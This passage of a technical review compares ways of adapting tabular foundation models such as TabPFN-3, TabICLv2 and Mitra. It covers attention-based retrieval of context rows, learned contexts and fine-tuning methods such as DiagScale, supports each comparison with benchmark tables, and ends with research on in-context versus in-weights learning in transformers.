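| TabPFN, retrieved context | 0.864 | 0.916 |
| LoCalPFN | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.861 | 0.931 |

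On the larger tables, retrieval alone closed about two thirds of the gap between TabPFN and XGBoost without changing TabPFN's weights. Fine-tuning on random contexts also improved TabPFN, but switching that tuned model to retrieved contexts brought no further gain. To benefit from both, the model needed retrieved contexts during fine-tuning as well as at prediction time.

Giving each query row its own context requires much more computation. With one shared context of 1,000 rows and 10,000 queries, attention makes about 11 million comparisons per layer. With a separate context of 1,000 rows for each query, it makes about 10 billion. During fine-tuning, Thomas and colleagues reduced this computation by retrieving the neighbours of one random training row and splitting them into context and query rows, so that many queries shared a context from the same neighbourhood.

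### Retrieval by attention

Distance in the original columns treats every feature as equally relevant. The model's own attention is a better guide to which rows it uses, and the developers of LimiX built a retrieval method on it. Ning and colleagues adapted the method to a frozen TabPFN-3:

1. Run the model on the whole pool of labelled rows and record how much attention each query row pays to each of them in the last layer.
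2. Keep the 500 rows with the most attention for each query.
3. Group queries that retrieved similar rows. A batch of 50,000 queries starts with 25 groups.
4. Combine the rows retrieved by each group into one context, and run the frozen model again with that context.

Predictions from a selected context could differ from full-context predictions simply because the context is smaller or because the queries are grouped. To control for this, Ning and colleagues kept the same groups and context sizes but filled each context with random rows. The table gives the log loss (lower is better) and the typical number of rows in a selected context.

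| Table | Pool | Typical context | Full pool | Random rows | Selected rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 500,000 | 40,794 | 0.0728 | 0.1613 | 0.0558 |
| Poker | 900,000 | 73,731 | 0.3928 | 0.5272 | 0.0469 |
| Higgs | 900,000 | 85,188 | 0.4885 | 0.5018 | 0.4859 |
| Higgs | 2.9 million | 154,159 | 0.4759 | 0.4911 | 0.4717 |

Selection cut the loss by 65% on Covertype, 91% on Poker and 3% to 4% on Higgs compared with random rows. Random rows are a weak baseline, though, because sampling them discards most of the data. Compared with the full pool, selection cut the loss by 23% on Covertype and 88% on Poker, but only about 1% on Higgs.

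Poker is an unusual table because its label, the type of hand that five cards make, follows exactly from the features. There are only 2.6 million hands, and many are equivalent after swapping suits. A pool of 900,000 rows probably contains a near-equivalent of almost every query, which would explain why finding the right rows helps so much. Higgs is noisy, and a small set of collisions isn't enough to determine the label of the next one.

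Selecting rows by attention also worked better than selecting them by distance. Ning and colleagues tested a version that gives each group of queries the 100,000 rows nearest to its centre. Compared with using the full pool, this version raised the loss by 68% on Covertype and lowered it by only 12% on Poker.

On 15 smaller tables from TabArena, retrieval clearly improved results on two and worsened them on two. The error fell by 5.4% on a table of astronomical objects and rose by 8.9% on one of wine quality. The share of total attention that the 500 rows receive does not predict whether retrieval helps. It was 41% on the wine table, where the error rose, and 14% on a table of diamond prices, where results improved slightly.

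### Pools larger than memory

Retrieval can also draw on more rows than the model can take at once. In Ning and colleagues' setup, TabPFN-3 ran with 4 million context rows on an 80 GB graphics processor and ran out of memory at 4.5 million. For larger pools, they scored the rows in blocks of 2 million and selected 500 rows for each query, drawing from the blocks in proportion to each block's size. They could not rank all the scores together because attention weights sum to one within each block.

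On Higgs, a pool of 10 million rows gave a 3.5% lower loss than a full context of 4 million, but took 3.9 times as much computation. On US_Accidents, a table of road accidents, a pool of 7.7 million rows lowered the loss by 5.2% and took 2.1 times as much computation. Compared with these results, carefully tuned boosted trees did slightly worse on Higgs and better on US_Accidents.

Some groups of queries on Higgs together retrieved more than 4 million different rows. Dropping the rows that received the least attention made the loss rise from 0.463 with a pool of 6 million rows to 0.485 with 10 million. Splitting the groups in two instead, and keeping every row, lowered the loss to 0.456. Rows that receive little attention may therefore matter when there are many of them, although splitting a group also changes which queries share a context.

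### When similar rows mislead

The same method failed badly on COMET_MC, a table with four features and two classes, one of which makes up only 1.7% of the rows. Ning and colleagues used a pool of 900,000 rows:

| Context | Log loss | AUC | Typical share of the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0.0151 | 0.998 | 1.7% |
| Selected by attention | 0.2302 | 0.950 | 40.3% |
| Random rows, same number | 0.0158 | 0.998 | 1.7% |
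| Selected, with class shares restored | 0.1270 | 0.569 | 1.7% |

Predicting a 1.7% chance of the rare class for every row, regardless of its features, would give a log loss of 0.086. Retrieval therefore made an excellent model's probabilities worse than this baseline's.

A context of the same size filled with random rows did almost as well as the full pool, so the small size was not the cause. But different queries kept retrieving the same rows. A typical group of 2,270 queries made 1,135,000 retrievals but found only 977 different rows, about 40% of them from the rare class.

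A PFN estimates how common each class is from its share of the context, as if the context were a fair sample of the table. Suppose a query's features are ten times as likely in the common class as in the rare one. With the true class shares in the context, the predicted probability of the rare class is 0.2%. If the rare class makes up 40% of the context, that probability rises to 6.3%. For a row that belongs to the common class, the log loss then rises from 0.002 to 0.065. This shift hardly changes the order of the queries within a group, which may be why the AUC stayed as high as 0.950.

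The wrong class shares are only part of the problem. Ning and colleagues corrected the shares by replacing some rare-class rows with random common-class rows. The loss fell to 0.127, still above 0.086, but the AUC dropped to 0.569, not far above chance. Random contexts with the same size and class shares gave an AUC of 0.998, so the retrieved rows must also have been unrepresentative within their classes.

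One possible reason that selecting rows by attention raises the loss is that TabPFN-3's context vectors contain the labels, so attention can favour one class. Choosing rows by their features alone leaves the class shares at any given point unchanged. On COMET_MC, with a pool of 2.9 million rows, selection by distance raised the loss by 11%, while selection by attention made it about 25 times as high. But the contexts chosen by distance were also much larger, so this comparison does not prove the explanation.

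The failure shows a limit of retrieving rows by similarity. The rows most relevant to a query provide little information about how common each outcome is, and a model that receives only those rows has no other source for it. With a full context, the model can attend mostly to the relevant rows and still get the frequencies from the rest.

### More varied rows, or one good context

A related weakness of retrieval is that the nearest rows are often near-copies of one another. To address this, *TabDivER* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first finds candidates by similarity of features, without using labels. It then picks rows one at a time, rewarding similarity to the query and penalising similarity to rows already picked.

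For example, suppose the first pick is row A and both terms have equal weight. Row B has a similarity of 0.94 to the query and 0.99 to A, so it scores $0.5 \cdot 0.94 - 0.5 \cdot 0.99 = -0.025$. Row C has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and 0.70 to A, so it scores 0.05 and goes in before B, although B is closer to the query. TabDivER also penalises rows from dense regions and adjusts the balance between the two terms for each query.

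Gu and colleagues report that this improved four tabular foundation models across benchmarks with 118 tasks in total. It might not have prevented the failure on COMET_MC, where each query already had 500 different rows. That failure occurred because thousands of queries retrieved the same rows.

Chen and colleagues' method, VIP-COP, looks for one good context that all queries can share. It draws many random contexts, measures how well the frozen model predicts a labelled validation set with each one, and fits a linear regression that gives every row a value. Later rounds draw high-value rows more often, and the highest-value rows form the final context. The method can choose features in the same way. It needs no access to the model's weights or gradients, so it also works with commercial models that users can only query.

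Chen and colleagues report that their method beat random selection, clustering and several other baselines on 38 classification tables, with the first TabPFN and with TabICLv2. The regression assumes that the values of rows add up, which is not true of duplicates. Two copies of a useful row can both get a high value, although the second adds little. Drawing new contexts around the rows with the highest current values reduces this problem, because the regression then measures each row's value when other good rows are present.

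### Learning the context by gradient descent

The rows in the context do not have to be real. Feuer, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2024), in *TuneTables*, replaced a large table $D$ with a small set of artificial rows $C$, which they trained by gradient descent through the frozen model:

$$C^* = \arg\min_C \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, C;\, \theta_0).$$

This is the same loss as in fine-tuning, but the gradient updates the context instead of the weights $\theta_0$. The artificial rows are vectors in the model's internal format, so they need not correspond to any possible row of the table. Their labels are fixed in advance and split equally among the classes. The first TabPFN could not handle more than ten classes, so for tables with more, Feuer and colleagues also retrained the model's output layers, which does change some of the weights.

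On 98 classification tables, TuneTables had the best average rank of 20 methods, though its lead over the next two was not statistically significant. Its options for small tables include the ordinary TabPFN, and learned rows became the better choice at around 800 real rows on average. The learned rows often worked as well alone as with real rows. Without real rows, prediction was about nine times as fast as with TabPFN on a 3,000-row sample, but the total time including training was more than seven times that of boosted trees.

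Like tuned weights, learned rows must be retrained before changing or deleting a real row has any effect. Their advantage in accuracy also came from a model that could not take the whole table. When Ning and colleagues added optimised rows to a full context, the rows typically made almost no difference.

### Imitating a longer context

*Closing the Context Gap* (Zeldes, 2026) instead keeps a random subset of the real rows and corrects the model's internal vectors. The method generates 1,000 artificial query rows and runs the frozen model on them twice, once with the full context and once with a subset of it, for example 10%. It then fits a linear map that predicts the difference between the two sets of last-layer vectors. At prediction time, the model uses the short context and adds the predicted difference to its vectors. Fitting the map takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor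 and needs no labels beyond those in the full context.

Zeldes tested a correction for TabPFN-3 and TabFM on 38 classification tables. With 10% of the rows in context, the corrected TabPFN-3 typically did as well as the uncorrected model with 23.5%, and the corrected TabFM did as well as the uncorrected model with 20%. For contexts of 10% to 50% of the rows, the correction improved the score in about 80% of cases. At each size, it closed at least a third of the gap to the full-context score on the median table for TabPFN-3, and at least a quarter for TabFM. These figures leave out the few cases in which the short context was already as good as the full one.

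Using a tenth of the rows cuts the comparisons among context rows to a hundredth, a large saving if some loss of accuracy is acceptable. But the map, like tuned weights, contains information about the table. For TabPFN-3, it has about 263,000 numbers for each of the eight predictions that the model averages, compared with 12,672 multipliers in Ning and colleagues' light fine-tuning.

### Is retrieval still worth its cost?

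Earlier versions of TabDPT retrieved a separate context for every query. In *TabDPT-Turbo*, Hosseinzadeh, Labach and colleagues (2026) dropped this step and instead pretrained the model on contexts of up to 32,000 rows. All queries now share one context, which can hold at least 100,000 rows. On the same hardware, the new model took 0.19 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with 0.64 for TabPFN-3 and 7.75 for TabICLv2.

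Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also tested whether retrieval would improve the new model. With fewer than 8,192 retrieved rows per query, it did worse than with the full context. With 8,192, the average AUC rose from 0.915 to 0.917 and the average $R^2$ from 0.80 to 0.83, but prediction took nearly 1,000 times as long. They call the difference negligible, which is fair for classification. In regression, though, the unexplained variation fell by 15%, and some users would accept slower prediction for that improvement.

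The test may also underestimate the benefit of retrieval, because the model was never trained on retrieved contexts, and LoCalPFN improved most when it was trained on them. The amount of computation also depends on the method. Ning and colleagues' grouped queries needed two to four times as much computation as a full context on the largest pools, not hundreds of times as much. The result on Poker shows that a model can have all the rows in its context and still fail to use the relevant ones.

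## When does fine-tuning beat a frozen model given the same rows?

A frozen model compares rows in the same way whatever its context contains. Fine-tuning can adjust that comparison to the table at hand, and the tuned model can still take the same rows as context, so it should do at least as well. In three studies that tested this, fine-tuning gave a clear gain in one, a frequent and sometimes large loss in another, and a small gain in the third. Differences in training probably explain most of the disagreement.

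### How to fine-tune a model that reads its training data

An ordinary neural network trains on pairs of a row and its label, but a tabular foundation model also needs context rows. Most recipes therefore keep the format of pretraining. At each step, the software splits the labelled table $D$ into query rows $Q$ and context rows $C$, and takes a gradient step on

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \log p(y \mid x, C;\, \theta).$$

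Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but it takes every split into context and query rows from one table, while pretraining draws a new table at each step. The query rows must stay out of the context, or the model could find each row there and copy its label.

After fine-tuning, the model normally takes the whole table as context again. The code in *mitra finetune*, for Amazon's model Mitra-v2, tunes several copies of the model and holds back a different part of the table from each one to check its progress. At prediction time, it adds the held-back part to that copy's context, so that its context contains the whole table.

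The sizes of $C$ and $Q$ vary a lot between recipes. In *On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models*, Rubachev, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2025) predicted 1,024 rows per gradient step and used all the other training rows as context. Large query sets helped. On a table of Californian house prices, the frozen model's error was 0.398. Tuning reduced it to 0.396 with two query rows per step, 0.384 with 128 and 0.382 with 1,024.

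Parameter-efficient methods use the same loss but train fewer numbers. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 512-by-512 matrix and $r = 8$, it trains 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. Other methods train only the output layers, a few of the attention layers or the biases, which are constants the network adds after each multiplication. Rubachev and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between these methods and full fine-tuning. LoRA was slower than full fine-tuning, taking 328 seconds on the Californian table compared with 155. The frozen model took 12.

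### A clear gain on TabPFN v2

Rubachev and colleagues tested TabPFN v2 on tables with about 15,000 rows on average, all small enough to tune on one 80 GB graphics processor with the entire table in context. They measured each method's improvement over a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that they trained and tuned on each table:

| Method | Mean improvement over the MLP |
|---|---|
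| TabPFN v2, frozen | 1.15% |
| TabPFN v2, frozen, eight predictions averaged | 1.23% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 2.35% |
| TabM, tuned (neural network trained on each table) | 2.54% |
| TabPFN v2, fine-tuned | 3.17% |
| TabPFN v2, five fine-tuned copies averaged | 3.90% |

TabPFN v2 performed worse than boosted trees when frozen but outperformed them after fine-tuning. The test rows in this comparison were a random sample of each table, and both the frozen and fine-tuned versions were less stable when the test rows came from a later period.

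The gain varied widely between tables. The error fell by 42% on Pol and by 4% on the Californian house prices.

Fine-tuning also helped more when there were more training rows. Rubachev and colleagues repeatedly halved the training sets of four tables, down to between 200 and about 800 rows. The trend was clearest on two of the tables, and with few rows the benefit was often within the noise. They kept the validation set, which is used to decide when to stop training, at full size. Someone with only 200 labelled rows would have to take the validation rows from those 200, so fine-tuning is probably even less useful on small tables than this experiment suggests.

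### Losses across six models

Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*. They work at Lexsi Labs, which developed two of the six models they compared, OrionMSP and OrionBiX. They tested the models on 245 classification tables from three benchmark suites: 155 from TALENT, 63 from OpenML-CC18 and 27 from TabZilla.

They compared the frozen models with models trained in two ways, both of which update all the weights. "Meta-learning" draws random context and query rows from the table, 48 to 512 context rows at a time, for five passes through the data. "Supervised fine-tuning" runs for up to ten passes and ends early if the validation score stops improving.

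The researchers also measured calibration, that is, whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If 70% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, the gap for that group is 0.10. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. These are the results on TALENT for five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy: frozen | Meta-learning | Supervised | Calibration error: frozen | Meta-learning | Supervised |
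|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| TabICL | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.767 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| OrionMSP | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.791 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| TabDPT | 0.841 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| OrionBiX | 0.835 | 0.816 | 0.770 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.075 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, TabPFN's accuracy barely changed, while TabICL's fell by eight percentage points and its calibration error more than tripled. On TabZilla, TabICL's accuracy fell from 0.873 to 0.567. Across these five models and three suites, supervised fine-tuning lowered average accuracy in all 15 cases. Meta-learning raised it in only two, both with TabPFN. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to use meta-learning by default because its gains are "modest but reliable".

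The effect of fine-tuning varied by type of table. Supervised fine-tuning raised TabPFN's accuracy from 0.913 to 0.935 on tables with more than 100 features, but lowered it from 0.878 to 0.857 on tables with more than 10,000 rows. The drop on tables with more than 10,000 rows is contrary to the trend that Rubachev and colleagues found with the same family of models.

The paper's optimistic conclusions may come partly from its ranks, which can't be compared across strategies because Tanna and colleagues ranked the models separately within each one. OrionMSP's accuracy fell on all three suites after meta-learning, yet its average rank went from 3.76 to a better 2.26. The frozen models were ranked among ten methods, including boosted trees, while the tuned models were ranked only against one another. A middling method would rank about 5.5 among the ten and about 3.5 among the tuned models.

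### A probable fault in the Mitra scores

The sixth model, Mitra, had a frozen accuracy of 0.39 on TALENT, 0.36 on OpenML-CC18 and 0.32 on TabZilla. Other researchers' results make these scores hard to believe. In tests by Biloš and colleagues, frozen Mitra reached 86.0%, slightly higher than TabPFN v2. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), who introduced the model in *Mitra*, reported 0.858 for a tuned and averaged version on three benchmarks, including TabZilla.

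The scores look like those of a model that gives nearly the same answer for every row. On the tables that Tanna and colleagues used to study fairness, frozen Mitra had an accuracy of 0.69 and a weighted F1 score, a measure that penalises ignoring a class, of 0.58. A classifier that always names a class with a 69% share would have an F1 of

$$0.69 \cdot \frac{2 \cdot 0.69 \cdot 1}{0.69 + 1} \approx 0.56.$$

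Mitra's rate of positive predictions also differed by only 0.02 between demographic groups, compared with about 0.3 for the other models, but a model that gave every row the same answer would look fair by this measure too.

A fault in the set-up, such as wrong preprocessing or mismatched labels, is therefore much more likely than a failure of the model. Mitra's rise from 0.39 to 0.64 under meta-learning should not count as evidence for fine-tuning.

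### A small gain on newer models

Ning and colleagues fine-tuned three stronger models on the 51 tables of TabArena. After each run, they compared the tuned model with the original on validation rows and kept the original weights if no tuned version did better. The results of full fine-tuning include these cases:

| | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo gain | 25 | 77 | 28 |
| Median change in error | −0.10% | −0.34% | −0.08% |
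| Mean change in error | −0.64% | −1.30% | −0.32% |
| Largest reduction on one table | 5.9% | 10.9% | 5.8% |
| Tables improved | 37 of 51 | 35 of 51 | 31 of 51 |
| Runs that kept the original weights | 36% | 28% | 24% |

A 25-point Elo lead means an expected win rate of 54%, and a 77-point lead means 61%. About 9 of TabICLv2's 77 points come from different inference settings, because the frozen model also did better in the researchers' set-up than in the published results.

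Another reason the gains may be slightly too high is that Ning and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its test results on the same benchmark. When they chose the rate on four fifths of the tables and tested it on the rest, TabPFN-3's gain fell from 25 to 21 points, while TabICLv2's stayed at 77. They chose TabFM's rate on only five tables, which they had picked because fine-tuning helped the other two models on them.

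Other methods can produce a gain of this size with less computation. Averaging 32 predictions of the frozen TabPFN-3 instead of eight added 21 Elo points in a quarter of the computing time that light fine-tuning took. Switching to a better frozen model helped more than either extra averaging or light fine-tuning. Frozen TabFM took 19 GPU-hours and rated higher than TabPFN-3 did after light fine-tuning and a search over 96 configurations, which took 253. *TabICLv2* similarly reports that its untuned model beat a version of TabPFN-2.5 with tuned settings, averaged predictions and extra training on real tables.

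### Why the studies disagree

Being able to keep the original weights probably matters most. In the experiments by Ning and colleagues, validation rejected every tuned version in a quarter to a third of the runs. TabICL's average loss of eight percentage points means that many runs ended with far worse weights than they started with. Comparing the tuned model with the frozen one on held-out rows would normally catch this, but early stopping alone does not if it only picks the best of several bad versions.

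The studies also used different learning rates. Rubachev and colleagues tried ten rates on every table and kept the best one. Tanna and colleagues used rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005, while the best rate for TabPFN-3 in the third study was 0.000001, a tenth of the lowest of these. But Ning and colleagues also found that TabICLv2 improved at all five rates they tried, from 0.000001 to 0.0001. That range includes the rates at which the older TabICL did so badly, so the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the losses.

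Both strategies trained TabICL to predict from context, even though "supervised fine-tuning" sounds like training on single rows without any. According to a separate report on TabTune, the software library behind the experiments, supervised fine-tuning for TabICL and Mitra splits each batch in half and uses the first half as context for the second (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025). The comparison therefore cannot show that keeping the context format protects a model.

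The two strategies build the context differently. In meta-learning, the library renumbers the classes for each split and discards splits in which a query row belongs to a class that the context lacks. It describes no such rule for the half-batches. If a table has many classes and the batches are small, some query rows will have labels that never occur in their context. Training on such cases would teach the model to guess classes without evidence, which could explain some of the damage. Training with a context of a few dozen or a few hundred rows also prepares the model poorly for predicting from thousands. Rubachev and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping nearly the whole table in context.

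The library has a similar weakness with LoRA. It automatically switches to full fine-tuning when the low-rank additions do not fit a model's architecture, so some results labeled parameter-efficient may come from training all the weights. TabICL's accuracy under supervised LoRA was 0.569 on TALENT and 0.817 on OpenML-CC18, while full fine-tuning gave 0.767 and 0.684. LoRA did worse on the first benchmark and better on the second, which suggests unstable training more than a real difference between the methods.

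Fine-tuning sometimes loses for reasons other than poor training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN v2 as a baseline for Mitra and found that its rating fell from 1,107 to 1,085. The drop is small, equivalent to winning 47% of comparisons with the frozen version, but it is larger than the margin of error. Rubachev and colleagues got a clear gain from the same model by choosing a learning rate for each table. A careful recipe therefore most plausibly gives a small gain on a table with thousands of rows, while a careless one can cause a much larger loss.

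### What changes inside the model

Rubachev and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning improves how TabPFN v2 judges which context rows resemble the query. To test this, they computed a plain average of the context labels, weighted by each query row's last-layer attention to the context rows, before and after fine-tuning. Results for the first four tables below are root mean squared errors (lower is better), and those for the last two are accuracies (higher is better).

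| Table | Whole model, frozen | Whole model, tuned | Attention average, frozen | Attention average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.398 | 0.382 | 0.473 | 0.407 |
| House | 3.105 | 2.960 | 3.404 | 3.313 |
| Diamond | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.155 |
| Pol | 4.830 | 2.801 | 6.845 | 3.165 |
| Churn | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.856 | 0.866 |
| Adult | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.872 |

The attention average improved on all six tables. On the California house prices, its error fell by 0.066, four times as much as the whole model's error did. The other parts of the frozen network must already have made up for much of what the attention weights missed.

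Fine-tuning also concentrated attention on fewer context rows for at least 80% of the query rows in the California, Adult and Diamond tables. In House and Pol, attention spread more widely for most query rows, but the largest gains in accuracy still came from rows whose attention had narrowed.

These results fit the view that the model works by retrieval, but they don't establish the direction of cause and effect. The context vectors contain the labels, and by the last layer the query's vector probably contains a good prediction of the query's label. The model could then attend to rows whose labels match that prediction. In that case, any improvement in the earlier layers would make the last layer's attention look better, even if the similarity measure contributed nothing. A cleaner test would let fine-tuning change only how the model compares vectors.

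### Training only the comparison

Ning and colleagues built such a test, starting with 25 ways of fine-tuning parts of TabPFN-3. The model multiplies each query vector by learned scaling factors, which help it handle long contexts. Training only the 1.03 million weights that compute these factors gained 26 Elo points, while training all 58.3 million weights gained 25. LoRA gained at most 15 points, and training only the biases gained 4.

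The scaling factors have one component that depends on the length of the context and another that depends on the query. On three tables examined closely, training the length component alone gave 93% to 106% of the improvement from training both. For a table with a fixed number of context rows, the length component is the same for every query, so it is one fixed multiplier per dimension.

This led to the light form of fine-tuning mentioned earlier, which Ning and colleagues call DiagScale. It freezes all the pretrained weights and multiplies each coordinate $q_j$ of the query vector by $1 + \delta_j$. The attention score then becomes

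$$\sum_j (1 + \delta_j)\, q_j k_j = q^\top \big(I + \mathrm{diag}(\delta)\big)\, k.$$

When every $\delta_j$ is zero, this is the frozen model's score $q \cdot k$. The derivative of the score with respect to $\delta_j$ is $q_j k_j$. So if a higher score for a context row would reduce the loss, a gradient step raises $\delta_j$ in the dimensions where the query and that row's key have the same sign, and lowers it where their signs differ.

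Suppose a query vector is $(1, 1)$ and two context rows have the keys $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, with labels 10 and 20. Both scores are 2, so the rows get equal weight and the prediction is 15. If training emphasizes the first dimension by setting $\delta = (0.5, -0.5)$, the scores become 3 and 1. Without the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, the first row now gets 88% of the weight and the prediction moves to 11.2. The method works like a nearest-neighbour search that stretches some axes and shrinks others, except that the axes are internal dimensions of the network and each attention layer has its own set.

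DiagScale did about as well as full fine-tuning on all three models:

| Model | Numbers trained | Share of all weights | Elo gain, DiagScale | Elo gain, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12,672 | 0.022% | 26 | 25 |
| TabICLv2 | 7,296 | 0.026% | 82 | 77 |
| TabFM | 53,760 | 0.003% | 20 | 28 |

The two methods also tended to help on the same tables, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 between their improvements. This suggests that much of what full fine-tuning learns is a correction to how the model measures similarity between rows. The frozen model has to infer from the context alone which differences matter in a table, while fine-tuning adjusts this through gradient steps on the table's labels.

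Ning and colleagues found that the trained scaling factors mostly changed the relative importance of dimensions and did little to sharpen attention uniformly. Raising all the multipliers together would have sharpened it uniformly, concentrating attention on the top-scoring rows without changing their order.

"Similarity" also has to include more than the similarity between rows. TabPFN-3 has 384 of these multipliers in its early stages, which process individual cells, and most of the rest in the later stage that compares whole rows. On the same three tables, training only the early 384 gave at least three quarters of the improvement from training the scaling modules. Fine-tuning on those tables seems mainly to have corrected how the model encodes the features, which affects every later comparison of rows.

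Fine-tuning can also help without changing the similarity scores directly. Training the value and output matrices with the query and key matrices frozen gained 19 Elo points, only slightly less than the 22 gained by training the queries and keys. Changes to the values in one layer alter the vectors that the next layer compares, so they can correct similarity indirectly, or they may improve the predictions in some other way.

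### Mitra-v2 and specialist tables

In November 2026, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) announced a new version of Mitra and described it as the leading single model on TabArena. According to *mitra finetune*, the set-up behind its rating of 1,775 tunes each copy of the model for up to 250 seconds, within a limit of one hour per task. The rating therefore reflects both the quality of the pretrained model and the effect of tuning. Several frozen models already had ratings above 1,850 in the October tables, though in a different pool.

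Amazon also offers Mitra-v2 as a frozen model through AutoGluon, its automated machine learning software. Users can turn on fine-tuning there, but according to the model's documentation, AutoGluon's default settings differ from the recipe behind the published ratings. The recipe mattered a lot in the earlier studies, so fine-tuning with the default settings may not match the published performance.

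Fine-tuning might be expected to help most in specialist fields, whose tables may look unlike anything in pretraining. The report on TabTune gives separate results for medical and financial tables, without error bars:

| Model and field | Frozen | Meta-learning | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2, medical | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| TabPFN v2, finance | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| TabICL, medical | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.708 |
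| TabICL, finance | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.686 |
| OrionMSP, medical | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| OrionMSP, finance | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.790 |

TabPFN v2 gained 1 to 1.5 percentage points in both fields, more than on the suites as a whole. But TabICL again lost heavily under supervised fine-tuning, and OrionMSP lost accuracy in medicine under both strategies. Fine-tuning can therefore still hurt performance in a specialist field, and the choice of model and recipe matters more than the field.

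### Predicting which tables will benefit

A few tables account for much of the improvement from fine-tuning. In the study by Ning and colleagues, the five tables that gained most from full fine-tuning accounted for 59% of all the error reductions for TabPFN-3, 48% for TabICLv2 and 62% for TabFM. Knowing in advance which tables these are would save a lot of computing time.

Ning and colleagues tried to predict the gains from fine-tuning, using 21 properties of each table and of the frozen model's predictions on it, such as the number of rows and features, missing values, class balance and the frozen model's error. The best combination explained about 1% of the variation in gains between tables (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.012). The most promising single property was how much the frozen model's predictions change when the software shuffles the columns or varies the preprocessing. For TabICLv2,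 its correlation with the gains was just over 0.4, but this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 147 relationships.

The number of rows was also a poor predictor, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.26. This is compatible with Rubachev and colleagues' finding that gains grow with more rows, because they varied the number of rows within the same table. Between tables, other differences evidently matter more. With only 51 tables, the correlation analysis could also have missed a moderate relationship.

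For now, the only reliable way to tell whether fine-tuning helps on a table is to compare the fine-tuned model with the frozen one on held-out rows. This takes extra computation and labelled rows that could otherwise be used for training. Small tables have few rows to spare, and a comparison on a few dozen can easily favour the wrong model.

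## Does the comparison come out the same outside tables?

Language models can also adapt through context or fine-tuning, but their ability to learn from examples in the input is a by-product of training to predict the next word, whereas tabular foundation models are pretrained entirely to predict labels from context rows. Language models also store a great deal of knowledge in their weights, so they can often answer without using the examples. The better method therefore depends on the task. Context tends to work better when a model must use new facts in ways the text did not spell out, while fine-tuning tends to work better when the model must learn a pattern from many examples.

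### Learning in the weights or from the context

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, use "in-weights learning" to mean predicting from associations stored during training. They trained small transformers on Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight labelled drawings followed by one to classify, and each character kept the same label throughout training. If the character to classify also appeared among the eight, the model could look up its label there or recall it from the weights.

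One test measured in-context learning with two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so a model that ignored the context would score 50%. The other measured in-weights learning with familiar characters and their usual labels, but left the query's character out of the context, so the model had to recall its label from the weights. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 1,600.

In-context learning became stronger when the training data was "bursty", meaning that the query's character appeared several times in the same sequence. It also strengthened with more characters, several possible labels per character and more varied drawings. These changes make it harder to memorise labels or more useful to look them up in the context. Language has similar properties. A rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for a million pages, and a word like "bank" has different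 meanings in different texts.

In most of these experiments, stronger in-context learning came with weaker in-weights learning. The model did both when character frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. It then memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this law. Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context on the same data.

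Tabular pretraining goes much further in this direction. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a training run with a new labelling rule in every context. There were more than 400 million rules in total, far too many to store in the weights. The synthetic tables used to train PFNs have the same effect, and so do real tables if they supply enough tasks, as in the experiments by Shaheen and colleagues.

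### Can a model lose the ability again?

Chan and colleagues trained their models for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning first appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. It faded even though every training sequence had the right answer in its context. Adding layers did not prevent the fading, and training on more characters only slowed it. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop it.

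The ability that replaces in-context learning may still use part of the context. In a simplified version of this set-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the model takes the available labels from the context and chooses between them using associations stored in its weights. For example, if the context contains the labels 7 and 12, the model can choose 7 without comparing any drawings, because it learned in training that this character goes with 7.

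*Dual Process Learning* (2024) observed a related decline in real language models. Early in MultiBERT's training, a classifier trained on the model's activations could identify the part of speech of random tokens, for which the weights held no useful information. By the end of MultiBERT's training, the classifier did no better than chance. The same decline appeared in Pythia-1.4B. It affects one narrow skill, working out the role of an unfamiliar token from its surroundings, and large language models still learn from examples in their context.

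*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall of in-context learning with a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor based on weights and one based on context. The paper also shows that fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts can bring out either behaviour.

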